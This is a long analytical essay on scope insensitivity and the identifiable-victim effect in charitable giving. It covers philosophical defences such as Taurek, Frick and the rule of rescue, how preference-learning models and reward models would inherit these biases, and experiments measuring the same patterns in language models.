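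Zameska says that identification matters because it is evidence that someone exists, not because it makes them more noticeable. This argument applies to few charity appeals, since the people in a famine report certainly exist, even if readers don't know their names. It therefore gives no reason to prefer Rokia to the millions of hungry children in Malawi.

### Prevention and the rule of rescue

Prevention raises a further puzzle, because if every duty to help is owed to a particular person, it is hard to say who is owed a measure such as a lower speed limit. The lower limit might prevent ten deaths a year, but it would also change the timing of every journey, and so who meets whom on the road. Nobody could later name the ten people it saved, and there may be no fact about who they are. Caspar Hare wrote about such "merely statistical people" in a 2012 article and in a chapter of the 2015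 volume.

One view is that a road safety measure is owed to every road user, because it makes all of them safer. But each of them then has only a small claim to it, which is the contractualist reason for putting rescue first. Another view is that people can have a duty to reduce deaths without owing it to anyone in particular, in which case prevention can be weighed against rescue on equal terms. In later work, Hare also argued for giving people priority simply because they are identified, though Rüger is not convinced.

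Medical ethicists call the preference for saving known people in immediate danger the rule of rescue. It tends to favour treatment over prevention, and has long been debated in HIV spending. Critics such as Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argue that the people saved by prevention are just as real as the patients saved by treatment. Suppose a city of a million people can either treat 100 patients who would otherwise die, or prevent 200 fatal infections spread evenly across the population. Prevention saves twice as many lives but lowers each resident's risk by only 0.02 percentage points. Each patient's claim is therefore about 5,000 times as strong as each resident's, so Frick's reasoning favours treatment.

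Taurek's argument about shared resources supports saving the larger number, at least for a city's public health service. People who paid for the service before they knew whether they would fall ill would have reason to choose the policy that saves more lives, because it would give each of them a better chance of being saved. This reason would not apply to patients who were already ill when the city set the policy.

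Defenders of rescue can also say that everyone benefits from living in a society that doesn't abandon people in plain sight. This could justify some extra spending on rescue, but the benefit has to be weighed against the other lives the money could save. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, notes that people think they have stronger obligations to identified victims. The preference is therefore more than a passing feeling, but people can be wrong about their obligations.

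### Practical reasons for a weak response

Some donors may value everyone equally and still respond weakly to numbers for practical reasons, most obviously a limited budget. But a household that offers $80 a year for the smallest bird programme could probably afford $160 for the largest, so its budget doesn't explain why offers hardly rose. A limited budget also doesn't justify choosing the less useful of two gifts that cost the same.

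Donors may also doubt large claims. Suppose one charity promises that a gift will help 10 people and another promises that it will help 1,000. A donor thinks the first promise has a 50% chance of being true and the second a 5% chance. If a false promise means that nobody is helped, the donor expects the gifts to help 5 and 50 people on average. A donor who values every person equally would then value a claim a hundred times as large only ten times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. This is sensible when a charity might be exaggerating. It is a less plausible explanation for why people offer similar amounts to save one sick child and to save eight, since neither number is hard to believe.

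Attention is limited as well. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models a trade-off between breadth, the number of parties and relationships someone keeps track of, and depth, the number of steps ahead they consider. In the simplest version of the model, doubling breadth roughly halves the depth a person can manage. Neglecting distant people can then be a rational use of limited resources, although the paper adds that this "does not excuse moral failings".

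The model helps to explain why people don't follow every crisis, but it is a poor defence for ignoring a number they have been given. A reasoner in the model can treat many similar individuals as one group, so 200,000 birds needn't take more effort to keep track of than 2,000. The model's standard for a good choice also adds up everyone's welfare, so it doesn't justify responding the same way whatever the number.

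### Clear errors and disputed preferences

Some of the findings are hard to defend on any of these views, while others follow from a view that serious philosophers hold.

| Finding | Possible defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Offers for 100 and 200 polar bears differ only when people see both projects | None, because the projects are the same either way | Clear error |
| Saving 98% of 150 lives gets more support than saving 150 lives | None, unless people doubt the second claim | Clear error |
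| A name or photograph raises gifts when the need is the same | Taurek permits personal preferences, but the name is not evidence of greater need | Error if the donor thinks the gift does more good |
| People give less for two children than for one | Splitting a gift might do less good | Otherwise an error |
| People make the same sacrifice for one person as for eight | Taurek's argument, or a limited budget | Disputed |
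| People prefer to save the same number of lives in a smaller group | Frick's comparison of individual prospects | Disputed |
| People rescue someone in certain danger instead of lowering many small risks | Contractualism and the rule of rescue | Disputed |

The preference for helping the smaller refugee camp need not be a failure of arithmetic. If nobody knows which refugees the water will save, each person in the smaller camp has a much better chance of being saved than each person in the larger one. Someone who compared individual claims, as Frick does, could therefore choose the smaller camp even though the water would save as many lives in either. People in the experiment probably didn't reason this way, and each saw only one camp.

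The same reasoning doesn't justify the donors in Pittsburgh giving more when the charity had already chosen a family. They didn't know which family it was, so as far as they could tell, each family's prospects were the same whether or not the charity had chosen.

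## What would an agent fitted to human giving learn?

A program that learns from people's choices only finds the weights that best predict those choices, so it can't separate clear errors from preferences that a reasonable person might defend, as philosophers can. If designers then use those weights as the objective of an artificial caring agent, the agent will act on both the errors and the preferences. How much of each it learns depends on the data and on what the designers assumed before they collected any.

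### Fitting a choice model

The standard method has four steps:

1. Describe each option by its features, such as how many people it helps and whether they are identified.
2. Write a formula that turns the features into a utility, a number for how attractive the option is. The formula contains unknown weights.
3. Turn the utilities into probabilities with the softmax rule. The chance of choosing option A is e^(utility of A) divided by the sum of e^(utility) over all the options.
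4. Search for the weights that give the highest likelihood, which is the probability of the choices people actually made.

Suppose 100 people choose between helping 1 stranger and helping 10, at the same cost, and another 100 choose between 10 strangers and 100. The utility of helping *n* strangers is *q* × *n*^*a*, where *a* is the sensitivity exponent and *q* is how consistently people choose the better option. The table compares these invented choices with the best fits when *a* can take any value and when *a* is fixed at 1.

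| Choice | Chose the larger group | *a* = 0.3, *q* = 1 | *a* = 1, *q* = 0.024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 strangers | 73% | 73% | 55% |
| 10 or 100 strangers | 88% | 88% | 90% |

If everyone counted equally, the second choice would have ten times as much at stake as the first (90 extra people instead of 9), so people should have agreed much more about it, but they agreed only a little more. The observed choices are about 850 times as probable with the first set of weights as with the second, so the program selects 0.3.

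Suppose a third set of people choose between one identified person and ten strangers, and split evenly. Ten strangers have a utility of 10^0.3, or about 2, so the identified person must also have a utility of about 2, twice that of a single stranger.

### What the agent would do

Here is how an agent with these weights would value some of its options, if it adds up the values of separate groups:

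| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 identified person | 2.0 |
| 10 strangers | 2.0 |
| 1,000 strangers as one group | 7.9 |
| 1,000 strangers as two groups of 500 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 strangers as ten groups of 100 | 39.8 |
| 1,000 strangers, one at a time | 1,000 |

The agent values one identified person as much as ten strangers, even though identification only doubles a person's weight, because with an exponent of 0.3 it takes 2^(1/0.3), or about 10, strangers to double the value of one. A weak response to numbers therefore magnifies any other preference in the model. The evidence on identification supports less than a doubling, but even the 26% increase in Small and Loewenstein's Pittsburgh experiment would make one identified person worth about 2.2 strangers. With the bird survey's exponent of 0.02, the same increase would make one identified person worth about 100,000 strangers.

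The agent's choices also depend on how someone has grouped the cases. It would rather help 1,000 people in two camps of 500 than 5,000 people in a single camp. If a clerk entered the single camp as two, the agent would choose the 5,000 instead, though nothing about the refugees had changed. An agent that handled applications one at a time would show no scope insensitivity, because *n* would always be 1.

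The exponent also affects decisions under risk. If the agent maximises expected utility, it will save 500 people for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving 5,000, which would save 2,500 on average. Nobody in the example made a choice involving risk, so this preference comes from applying the fitted curve to decisions the data didn't cover.

People are also less consistent than an agent that always takes the option with the highest utility. About 52% of people with these weights would help one identified person rather than nine strangers, whereas the agent would do so every time.

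### When the data contain the distortion

In the invented example, the weak response to numbers is in the choices themselves, so ten million more choices of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

More data helps keep a model from copying a strange result on a single question. The Moral Machine website has collected some 40 million judgements about which of two groups a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid both. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports one dilemma in which over 99% of 649 participants let the car kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. The paper's fitted model strongly predicted the opposite, because its weights came from millions of other dilemmas in which people behaved differently. But a weak response to numbers runs through most of the data on giving, so pooling the questions would preserve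 it.

### When the designers assume the curve

The first models fitted to the Moral Machine assumed that the value of saving people is proportional to how many are saved. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each character by features such as young, old or doctor, gives each feature a weight, and adds up the weights of everyone a choice would save. Three old men therefore count three times as much as one. The model estimates each respondent's weights partly from those of other people in the same group. After learning from eight of a person's judgements, it predicted the next five better than three simpler models did.

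We can infer little from that success about how people respond to numbers, because the three simpler models also added up the characters linearly. If respondents had valued *n* people at *n*^0.3, none of the four models could have represented it. An agent built on any of them would value a thousand people a thousand times as much as one because its designers chose a linear model.

Agrawal and colleagues made the same assumption in simple models of 15 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians, but they also trained a neural network that could learn a curved response to numbers. The simple models predicted better when data were scarce, but the network overtook them as the data grew, so the simple models were missing something systematic. Adding features for how the two groups differed, such as in age and sex, closed much of the gap, which suggests the simple models had mostly failed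 to account for who was on each side. A curved response to numbers may still explain some of the rest, but the Moral Machine is poorly suited to detecting one because it shows small groups side by side.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a curve instead of a straight line. They studied the preferences of language models rather than people, but the method would work for either. They asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, repeated each question in both orders, and estimated a utility for every outcome from how often the model chose it. For outcomes that were quantities of something, such as *N* lives saved in a given country, they then fitted

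*U*(*N*) = *s* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *s* is how steeply utility rises with numbers and *b* is the utility of a single unit. On this curve, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds no more than going from 10 to 100.

The diminishing value was partly a finding. The first stage gave every quantity its own utility, so the answers could have produced a straight line. The logarithmic curve fitted the estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o very closely when the quantities were amounts of wellbeing for various individuals.

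The evidence for the exact shape is limited. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any item that fitted the curve badly, which makes the remaining fits look better. They compared two curves for delayed rewards, but for quantities they describe fitting only a logarithmic curve. A power curve with a small exponent would look much the same as a logarithmic one over a limited range.

The third and more basic reason is that, as the paper explains, consistent preferences determine only the order of the utilities, not the distances between them. The distances come from how often the answers vary. If a model picks 10 lives over 1 about as reliably as it picks 100 over 10, the method will space the three utilities roughly equally. This may mean that further lives matter less to the model, or only that the two comparisons are equally easy for it. Questions about gambles can help distinguish these, since the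 value of a 50% chance of 100 lives depends on the distances. In the larger models, the utilities of gambles came close to the average utility of their outcomes, which is some evidence that the distances are meaningful. However, the gambles described in the paper involved money and events such as elections, not numbers of lives.

The curve also affects the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If both countries have the same *s*, a ten-to-one rate means the utility gap between them equals the utility gained by saving ten times as many lives. When utility hardly rises with the number of lives saved, that gap can be small. The bias may be real, but its size in lives depends on how flat the curve is, as it did when one identified person equaled ten strangers.

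Designers can avoid assuming any curve by training a language model directly on choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on votes that another language model cast for simulated citizens, whose profiles came from US census data. The small model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This training doesn't fix how the model should respond to numbers, so it would learn whatever response the votes contained. Because the votes were simulated, the experiment doesn't show what the model would have learned from real citizens' votes.

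### When a feature is missing

An agent can also ignore the number of people because nobody included it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a small model for deciding which households should get humanitarian aid first. The model is meant to learn from Allot, an online study in six languages. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. Allot scores every option on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until August 2030 so that future participants don't know how the scoring works.

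The core of AllotNet is a choice model like the one above. It has eight sets of weights, each meant to capture the outlook of a different type of participant. Each set has 15 weights: seven for the criteria, five for groups of beneficiaries, two for refusing everyone or splitting the budget, and one for how similar the beneficiary is to the participant. A small network, the gate, mixes the eight sets based on the participant's language, country and other details. A second network adds a minor correction to the result, and softmax then gives the choice probabilities. Training maximises the likelihood, with penalties that keep the weights small and stop the gate from sending everyone to the same set.

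A written set of rules converts a real household's questionnaire answers about matters such as food, income and shelter into scores between 0 and 1 on the seven criteria. Another network predicts how much cash, vouchers or food parcels would improve each household's situation. A planner then looks for the plans that reduce need the most per dollar, until the budget runs out. A person reviews the resulting queue, and the system is not allowed to reject anyone by itself.

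Two of the seven criteria have the same fixed value for every household, so they can't be used to distinguish between households. The other five measure the strength of a household's claim, using rates, percentiles and yes-or-no indicators. None of the seven measures how many people share the need, and the planner doesn't multiply by household size. Closing the same relative gap for eight people therefore scores the same as closing it for two.

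But the cost rises with household size. AllotNet's formula puts basic monthly needs at about $69 for two adults and $223 for eight, excluding extras for groups such as the elderly. Helping the larger household earns the planner the same score but costs more than three times as much, even though it is cheaper per person, at $28 against $34. This is the grouping problem again, since eight people count once if they live in one household but would count four times if they lived in four households of two.

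Nowak reports that when the planner divided $12 million among 400,000 simulated households, only 384 of the 1,000 with the highest moral scores received aid. The other 616 had almost the same scores and slightly greater need, but the typical cost of their basic needs was 55% higher, mainly because the households were larger. One household whose income left 97% of its basic needs unmet got nothing, while another with a gap of under 6% got help because $40 was enough to close it. The second case also reflects that the planner favors gaps it can close with little money, so accounting for household size would not correct everything.

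AllotNet has never learned from human choices, so human bias did not produce this result. Nowak specified the preferences of a simulated population, trained the model on 93 million of that population's choices and held back another 5 million to check the model's predictions. The only real responses were 206 from 12 people testing the website, and Nowak excluded them. The model recovered the simulated population's ranking of the seven criteria exactly and passed all sixteen planned checks. But the simulated participants judged options by those same criteria, with some added favouritism towards certain groups. Headcount was missing from both the model and the simulated population's preferences, so recovering those preferences could not reveal the omission.

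The missing headcount will matter differently once real people take part. If participants favour larger families, a model without headcount can't learn that directly. It might put too much weight on something that tends to accompany large families, such as a shortage of food. Nowak lists the omission as a limitation and says it remains to be analysed whether participants give weight to dependants.

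AllotNet has a safeguard called clean mode, which is the default for real decisions. Once the model has learned how much participants favour particular groups or people like themselves, clean mode sets those weights to zero. Nowak argues that nobody can trust that a bias has been switched off until there is evidence that the model can detect it. In the simulation, the model did detect the planted favouritism towards similar people, and traced it mainly to one of the eight sets of weights. Clean mode changes nothing on household questionnaires, because the rules that produce the scores don't record group membership.

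Clean mode works only for preferences that have their own weights. It can't supply a missing headcount, and it couldn't remove an identifiable victim effect. Every beneficiary in Allot has a name and a short history, so the choices can't be used to compare named beneficiaries with unnamed ones, and AllotNet has no weight for identification that clean mode could set to zero.

### When the raters differ

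Facts about the people choosing can also be missing. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a model fitted by the same softmax method learns to score answers as the raters would. This model usually has no record of who each rater was or what they cared about.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded influences "hidden context". They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of options equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating another option. The resulting ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

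Suppose 60% of raters value a named child at 2.1 and a hundred strangers at 2.0, while the other 40% count people and value the child at 1 and the strangers at 100. The average utility is 1.66 for the child and 41.2 for the strangers. But the child wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model ranks the child first, even though the majority's preference is slight and the minority's is very strong. Ranking by average utility has problems too, because it requires both groups' utilities to be on the same scale, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to follow whoever has the most extreme preferences.

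The result also affects how a model learns to value numbers. The Borda count uses only each rater's ranking of the options, so very high and very low utilities have much less influence. Suppose raters value everyone equally, and so always choose the larger group when they compare groups of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 1,000 people. With the usual small penalty on large utilities, which keeps them from growing without limit, the fitted utility rises as much from 10 people to 1,000 as from 1 to 2, because each is one step in the ranking. The model therefore learns a flattened response to group size, even though the raters' own values rise in proportion to it. The shape of that response depends on which group sizes the designers included, much as a death toll's impact in decision by sampling depends on which other tolls a person remembers.

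An experiment with chatbot data suggests that hidden context matters in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scoring models on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both kinds of comparison, without labels to tell them apart, did so 25.1% of the time.

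Some hidden context is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the unrecorded influences add the same kind of random noise to every option, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. Ordinary carelessness might fit that description, but a tendency among some raters to respond only to named victims doesn't, because it affects some options and not others. Siththaranjan and colleagues further proved that no method can recover the ranking by average utility in every case from comparisons with hidden context alone.

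### When the agent would not inherit the patterns

A low exponent makes no difference to many decisions. An agent with an exponent of 0.3 still prefers helping 1,000 strangers to helping 999 if the cost and everything else are the same, as would an agent with any value curve that keeps rising. The exponent matters when the agent has to weigh numbers against something else, such as cost, risk or a recipient's identity, or when it adds up the values it assigns to separate groups.

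Designers can also use people's choices about one person at a time to estimate the weights for what makes a life go better or worse, and then program the agent to multiply by the number of people affected. People's response to numbers would then never enter the model. Taurek and Parfit disagreed about whether one ought to multiply in this way, and the fitting procedure can't answer that ethical question.

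A model fitted to the judgements that officials in Toma and Bell's study made when comparing options side by side would learn a considerably stronger response to numbers than one fitted to their judgements of one option at a time. If the low exponent comes from people's difficulty handling numbers, a model that accounts for this difficulty might infer a concern for others that is closer to proportional to the number of people affected.

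An agent is not equally likely to learn both patterns. If fitted to the large replication by Majumder and colleagues, it would learn almost no preference for an identified child, but it would offer about the same for eight children as for one. If fitted to the first Rokia experiment, it would learn a strong preference for Rokia over the statistics, but the data wouldn't show which difference between the two letters caused it.

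A model can be used to predict human giving without being used to decide whom to help. A charity might use one to forecast how much each version of a letter will raise, and for that purpose an accurate model should include every bias that donors have. The agent takes on these biases only if someone uses the fitted utilities to decide whom to help.

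## Do language models show these patterns?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its answers to suit human raters, a stage called post-training. Neither stage fits the model to donation records. The text includes charity appeals, news stories about children trapped in wells, and the psychology papers that describe how people respond to them. A model could therefore pick up the patterns from how people write about victims, from what raters like, or from published accounts of the experiments.

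### Sixteen models with five dollars

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. Most of the experiments adapt those of Small and colleagues or Kogut and Ritov. In the first, the prompt tells the model it has earned $5 for a survey and can give some of it to Save the Children. The model then reads about either one hungry child, such as Rokia, or food shortages affecting millions, and picks a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5, though no money is actually donated.

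On average, the models gave $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims (d = 0.223). Individual models differed widely:

| Model | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 |
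| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 |
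| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Five models gave the identified child the full $5 every time, so they might have given more if the scale had allowed it. Two of them also gave the statistical victims $5 every time, so we can't tell which they favour. LLaMA 3 8B Base rarely answered in a usable form.

The models' average effect is close to the published human one. Lee and Feeley's figure of 0.10 for a single identified victim is a correlation, equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan describes the models' average as about twice the human one, but this compares two different measures. The models' average is clearly larger only when the human average is corrected for publication bias.

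The models' average effect is uncertain. Raiyan ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. The reported average of 0.223 comes from 3,726 trials, but the same trials give effects of 0.24 at the lower temperature and 0.10 at the higher one. Weighting these two effects by their number of trials gives an average of about 0.13, well below the reported one.

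For two models, changing the temperature reversed the result. GPT-5.2 gave the identified child 40 cents more at the lower temperature and a dollar less at the higher one. GPT-OSS-120B gave the child 40 cents less at the lower temperature and $2.20 more at the higher one. The table combines these opposite results into one figure for each model. Kimi K2.5, which has the largest effect, completed only 35 trials, compared with 130 for most of the others.

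The repeated trials also seem to add little information. The appeals came in five wordings, and for every model with a full set of trials, the average at each temperature is an exact multiple of 20 cents, as we would see if each wording drew the same answer every time. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly more to the statistical victims, which is consistent with one of the five stories about a child drawing $2 instead of $3 at the lower temperature. The results for each model therefore depend on its responses to a handful of texts.

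Treating each model as one participant makes more sense. The average d in the table is then 0.37, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.8, so another 16 models might show no preference for the identified child on average.

### Is post-training to blame?

Raiyan argues that post-training on human feedback strengthens the effect because raters reward warm answers. The main evidence is a comparison between two versions of LLaMA 3 70B. The effect size (d) is 0.47 in the base version, which had no post-training, and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version.

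The gap in dollars was similar in the two versions of the model. The base model gave the identified child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the instruction-tuned model gave 99 cents more. The standardized effect size tripled mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less, with every gift to the identified child at $5. Tuning raised gifts to both, by $1.89 for the child and $1.76 for the statistical victims. The $5 limit may have hidden a larger increase for the child, but the experiment can't show that it did.

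This is also the only usable pair of base and tuned models, because in the 8B pair one model always gave the maximum and the other produced few usable answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 have all had extensive post-training, yet they leaned towards the statistical victims. Raiyan calls the comparison of base and tuned models suggestive, but elsewhere describes the amplification as the most robust pattern in the experiments.

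*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of a related claim. The researchers asked models to answer social surveys as particular kinds of people, then compared the results with real people's answers. Most models leaned slightly towards kinder or more socially approved answers. In Qwen2.5, the instruction-tuned version leaned further this way than the base version at four of the five sizes tested.

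That is decent evidence that post-training makes models sound more benevolent, but it doesn't show that they favour known victims. A kinder model might give more to everyone, as LLaMA 3 70B did. Li and colleagues also found that three models leaned less towards kindness in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before answering.

### Telling a model how to think

In another experiment, Raiyan added instructions about how to reason before giving an answer. These are the results across all the models:

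| Instruction | Identified child | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction nearly tripled the effect. Raiyan suggests that a model reasoning step by step builds up sympathy for the child one sentence at a time, but did not analyse the reasoning to check. This is harder to judge because the answer form put the donation first and the explanation last. The "standard" instruction was also far from neutral, since it told the model to consider how many people could be helped and the most effective use of charitable dollars, which one might expect to shrink the effect.

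The last instruction, which Raiyan calls utilitarian, closed the gap mainly by increasing gifts to the statistical victims, whereas arithmetic in the Rokia experiments mainly reduced gifts to Rokia. But neither of Raiyan's appeals gave the number of lives a dollar would save, so the model had no figures to compare. The instruction may have worked by hinting at which answer the experimenter wanted.

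A more direct hint reduced the identifiable-victim effect much less. In a separate experiment, Raiyan told models that favouring identified victims is irrational and that they should try to be consistent. The effect was still 0.27, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 when the text only described how people react.

Teaching models about the identifiable-victim effect widened the gap from 36 to 54 cents, because gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents while gifts to the identified child stayed the same. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, although Raiyan describes it as a close replication. In the original study, the lesson made people give less to Rokia, the identified child.

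Raiyan also concluded that almost all the models knew about the effect but could not act on what they knew. But Raiyan named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model understood the effect or recognised it in the appeal.

Nine of the ten experiments, including all of these, told the model that it was in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would", so they partly measure how well a model imitates a human donor. The same model might answer differently if an aid agency asked it to allocate a budget without asking it to play a person.

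### Remedies that don't match the results

Raiyan's summary table lists three reliable remedies, but the results clearly support only the utilitarian instruction.

The second is joint evaluation. When models saw one appeal at a time, they gave the identified child $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78. When they divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. The gap grew from 16 cents to $1.19, but in the table, joint evaluation halves the effect. That figure compares the average gift to the child alone with an average of $2.85 in the joint condition, where Rokia actually received $2.47.

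The third is a set of arithmetic problems before the appeal, listed in the table with an 84% reduction. The baseline for that reduction is an effect of 0.51 in models that had just answered questions about their feelings. An ordinary appeal in these experiments produced an effect of about 0.15, so there was much less for arithmetic to remove. Models gave the identified child $2.84 after the arithmetic and $3.35 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims changed little. Like the original human study, the experiment had no group that did neither task.

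The table is also wrong to show teaching as lowering the effect from 0.35 to 0.19. The gap between gifts to identifiable and statistical victims grew, and 0.19 is how far gifts to the statistical victims fell, in standard deviations.

Raiyan recommends that anyone using a model to allocate aid tell it to reason about impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. This remedy has the most support, but Raiyan tested a similar instruction, not this exact wording. It needs to be tested on real allocation decisions, where the options differ in how much good they do.

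### A name, a story and a crowd

One experiment added details about a child step by step. Mentioning the child's age raised the models' average gift by 38 cents, the largest single increase. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full story raised it to $3.62. If identification itself made the models give more, adding the name should have raised the average. The story did more than identify the child, because it also described the child's life and illness.

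Another experiment compared children in the United States, Moldova and Mali, and found effects between 0.99 and 1.26, several times larger than in the first experiment. But the identified children were dangerously underweight and might die without help, while the statistics described children with "serious, treatable illnesses" or without enough medical care. A sensible donor might therefore give more to the identified child because that child's life was in danger. Among the identified children, the American child received 28 cents more than the Malian child, mostly because of one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

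A version of Kogut and Ritov's experiment avoids this problem, since every child in it was in mortal danger:

| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full story | $3.60 | $3.59 |

Identifying the children raised gifts for eight children more than for one, the opposite of the singularity effect. The bottom row matches the large human replication by Majumder and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence of scope insensitivity because Raiyan, unlike Kogut and Ritov, didn't say how much it would cost to save the children. A model could reasonably assume that $5 buys the same amount of treatment whether there is one child or eight.

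Raiyan also reports that the models' distress ratings partly explain why identification increased giving. But the answer form listed the donation before the ratings, so a model could have chosen ratings to match the donation it had already stated.

The experiment with the widest range of numbers described anywhere from one child to 3 million children facing severe hunger. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for 3 million, which is roughly 14 cents less for each tenfold increase in the number of children, or a sensitivity exponent of about −0.02. LLaMA 3 70B gave much less as the numbers rose, while gifts from Granite and Qwen3-235B hardly changed.

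Raiyan argues that a rational donor should give more when there are more victims, but there was no reason to do so here, because only the number in need changed, not the number a gift would help. Models also couldn't have given in proportion to the number in need, because the largest gift on the scale was only five times the smallest one above zero.

The decline looks like psychophysical numbing or compassion fade, but part of it may come from identification instead, because the single child had a name, Amara, and an age. Some versions made the larger numbers easier to picture by saying, for example, that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. This increased gifts at the two highest numbers but did not remove the decline.

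### Rating amounts alone or together

A fixed scale can also make a response to numbers look flatter than it is. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied this with money instead of victims. They asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. When a model rated the amounts one at a time, each appeared in a separate prompt.

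Marks and Vollberg tested nine post-trained models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, LLaMA 3.1 70B, LLaMA 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. When these models rated each amount on its own, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. They then ran GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions, one in which the model could see its earlier ratings and one in which it rated every amount in a single list. A second study replaced pounds with percentage changes in a share price.

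| Exponents for the two models | One at a time | With earlier ratings in view | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.16–0.20 | 0.34–0.56 | 0.87–0.98 |
| Share prices | 0.26–0.43 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.98–0.99 |

The largest win was 60 times the smallest. With an exponent of 0.2, it would feel about 2.3 times as good, and with an exponent of 0.98, about 55 times as good. People shift in the same direction under joint evaluation, but by less. The officials in Toma and Bell's study reached an exponent of only 0.59.

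The shift may have more to do with how models use the scale than with what they value. A model that rates a £5 win at 40 has only ten points left for anything better. If it sees the whole list first, it can save the top of the scale for £12. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that they did not test an unlimited scale. Answering with a list might also encourage a model to spread its numbers out. In the middle condition, though, the model gave one rating at a time and its ratings still moved closer to a straight line, which suggests that the list format is not the whole explanation.

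The models' choices also suggest that the steep curve comes from the rating task. Given a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more on average, and on at most 10% of those where it was worth less. A model can therefore rate a large win as feeling little better than a small one and still choose as if the difference matters.

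LLaMA 3.1 405B, a base model, had an exponent of about 0.07 when it rated amounts one at a time. Post-training can't have caused its curve. However, Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary because they collected it earlier with slightly different prompts.

These results concern the model's own imagined winnings, so they don't show that its response to lives would straighten in the same way. Comparison also doesn't always produce a straight line. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes.

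### A scope test for advisers

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave language models a survey of the kind economists use to value environmental goods. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality in rivers and lakes and add a tax of between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The policy covered the household's local watershed, a similar one elsewhere, or a region about 25 times larger that included the local one. They estimated each model's willingness to pay from the tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

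Alexander and Kling tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra). Some older models failed a more basic test than scope sensitivity, because they voted for even large taxes. When told their household income was $75,000, Haiku 4.5 voted yes to every tax in the first round, and GPT-4o mini voted yes to a $3,000 tax 87% of the time.

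The models passed almost every scored comparison that varied the size of the improvement, where the better policy delivered everything the lesser one did and more. Failures were more common when the size of the region varied. Cleaning up the whole region should be worth at least as much as cleaning up the local watershed inside it, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional cleanup less in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that the team could score.

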